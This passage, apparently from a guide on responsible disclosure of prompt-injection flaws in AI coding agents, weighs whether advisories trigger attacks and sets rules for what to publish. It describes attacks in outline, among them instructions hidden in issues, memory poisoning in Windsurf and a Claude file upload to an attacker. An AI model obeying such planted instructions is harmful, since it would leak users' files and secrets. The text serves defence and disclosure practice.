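People do attack agents, but there is little available evidence on whether published articles cause the attacks. Microsoft began studying Anthropic's GitHub action after seeing injection attempts in public repositories, but doesn't say whether the attempts came before or after any advisory. In August 2025 Rehberger mentioned several recent cases of criminals exploiting coding agents, but didn't connect them to published research. Bargury has argued on mbgsec that breaches of AI systems can stay hidden because most companies aren't looking for them. He cited a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, where someone had probed for ways to reach OpenAI, Gemini and Claude models, which is evidence of interest in AI services but not of prompt injection.

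The OpenClaw challenge shows that publicity can attract thousands of prompt-injection attempts, none of which succeed. The attempts still cost the organiser $500 in model use and led Google to suspend the account that received the emails. But an invitation to attack a test system is quite different from an article about a flaw in other people's software.

A common way to measure the effect would be the time from an advisory to the first recorded attack. A short time looks like proof that attackers read the advisory, but at least four other things can produce it:

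- **Earlier knowledge.** Attackers may have been using the flaw before the advisory. The attack on Cline's issue bot, for instance, came before the article about it.
- **Later detection.** Defenders often learn what to look for from the advisory, so attacks may seem to begin when the monitoring does.
- **The fix itself.** If the repair became public on the same day, attackers may have learned from the changed code.
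- **Background traffic.** Some of the attempts would have arrived without any publication.

If matching attempts arrive at random at an average of *λ* a day, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* days by coincidence is 1 − e^(−*λt*).

| Matching attempts on an ordinary day | Within 10 minutes | Within an hour | Within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 4% | 63% |
| 10 | 7% | 34% | Over 99% |
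| 100 | 50% | 98% | Over 99% |

An attempt within ten minutes of publication would therefore be unusual on a server that normally sees one a day, but not on one that sees 100. Interpreting the probes that followed Madhavapeddy's public fix to cohttp would require his server's log from the weeks before the fix.

Such data also can't show which level of detail mattered, because an advisory, an article and a payload often come out together and attackers don't say which they read. In a better study, researchers would start monitoring decoy agents before publication, then compare similar flaws published with and without payloads. They could also put a distinctive made-up word in each published text and watch for it. An invented program name in the Cline attack accidentally served this purpose by connecting the attacker to the researcher's test copy.

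Until someone does this, the main support for withholding payloads is the reasoning in the first table. The case for warning users is stronger, because people who don't know that a setting is dangerous have no reason to change it.

### Writing the public account

A researcher can convey the first three levels in a few sentences. For the issue bot, with invented details:

> Versions of the labelling bot up to and including 1.4.2 let the author of an issue close other people's issues. The bot sends the issue's text to a model and carries out whatever action the model outputs. You are exposed if your bot processes issues written by strangers. In our tests, a few sentences of ordinary English were enough to trigger the flaw. The maintainers have the exact text, and we will share it privately with developers of similar bots. To protect your project, you can install version 1.4.3 or switch the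 bot off.

Redaction should cover every copy of a payload, including those in screenshots, videos, test repositories and linked issues. For a Windsurf flaw that planted instructions in the agent's long-term memory, Rehberger withheld both the detailed video and the text, and promised to release them once Windsurf had stopped the leaks (Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*). With such a promise, other researchers know when to expect the material. Researchers can't control copies on other people's pages. For example, Willison's summary of Rehberger's series reproduced the instruction used against OpenHands.

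**Articles should not contain live instructions.** Live payloads are as risky in articles as in issues and pull requests, because agents read web pages for their users. Rehberger's article on invisible instructions includes the sample issue with its hidden text still in place. The hidden instruction is only to make a harmless change to some code, but an agent that reads the page still receives it. If developers need more than a description, the author can replace the destination and the harmful action with placeholders and check the page for invisible characters. A screenshot is only a partial solution because many models can read text in images. The author can send the working version on request in a password-protected file.

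**A disclosure should explain the limits of any workaround it recommends.** Embrace The Red's *Cline* recommends requiring approval before the agent reads files, but explains that this does not protect secrets already in the conversation. Rehberger advised Windsurf's users to review the agent's stored memories, and Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* tells readers to keep sensitive data away from Devin.

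Designing a good workaround can take as much thought as designing the attack. In *Cursor 0day*, the security firm Mindgard published an unpatched flaw in the code editor Cursor that let a malicious repository run a program as soon as someone opened it. The flaw didn't involve prompt injection, but it raised the same problem of how to warn users. Mindgard advises companies to block the program by its location instead of its hash, which an attacker can change, and individuals to open untrusted repositories only in a disposable environment. Cursor responded publicly only after the article appeared, more than six months after the private report, according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. Its response called the problem a shared responsibility.

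**A write-up should credit other finders.** Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* names Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, who had found the same flaw independently. Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the issue. Giving credit is fair, and it helps readers judge roughly how easy a flaw is to find and whether attackers are likely to know about it.

A bug bounty may pay only if the reporter agrees not to publish without the company's consent. Before submitting, the reporter should find out whether that restriction ends on a certain date and whether it still applies if the company rejects the report. A company may also ask for a report to be resubmitted through another channel, as Amazon did when it asked Rehberger to resubmit an emailed report through its HackerOne programme, which did not yet cover its AI products. The reporter should then check whether the new channel has different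 rules on publication. A reporter who cares more about publishing than about the money can ask to use an ordinary security contact.

### What to publish in four cases

The vendor's answer largely determines what a public account should contain, but vendors sometimes reverse a first refusal. Rehberger reported through HackerOne that a prompt injection could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker, up to 30 MB at a time. Anthropic first classified this as a model safety issue instead of a security vulnerability, then acknowledged that such leaks were in scope, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. A reporter whose finding is declined should reply once, describing the attack route and the harm, and say when they will publish.

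Researchers should also test whether a flaw is inherent in the model before concluding that it is. If a product can remove invisible characters, refuse an action or drop a permission, its flaw is fixable even though the model's weakness remains.

| Case | When to publish | Mechanism and settings | Payload | What users need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | With the advisory for a hosted service; for installed software, give the warning at once and the full mechanism after people have had time to update | Both, in full | Normally leave it out; share it privately with developers of products that may have the same path | The fixed version, and whether to replace keys or check for damage |
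| Fixable but unfixed | On the date given to the vendor, or earlier if attacks begin | All the settings that expose users, and only as much of the mechanism as they need to protect themselves | Withhold it | How to switch off the feature or limit the harm, and what the workaround doesn't cover |
| Declined as out of scope | After one request to reconsider and a short, stated wait | Both, if the vendor says that the behaviour is intended; otherwise as for an unfixed flaw | Withhold it if it can cause harm | The vendor's reason for declining, and which permissions make the behaviour dangerous |
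| Inherent in the model | Once the provider and the most exposed products have had a short time to reduce permissions | Both, in general terms that help developers limit the harm | Use a harmless demonstration, with the working text available privately for testing | That no update fully removes the risk, and what to keep away from the agent |
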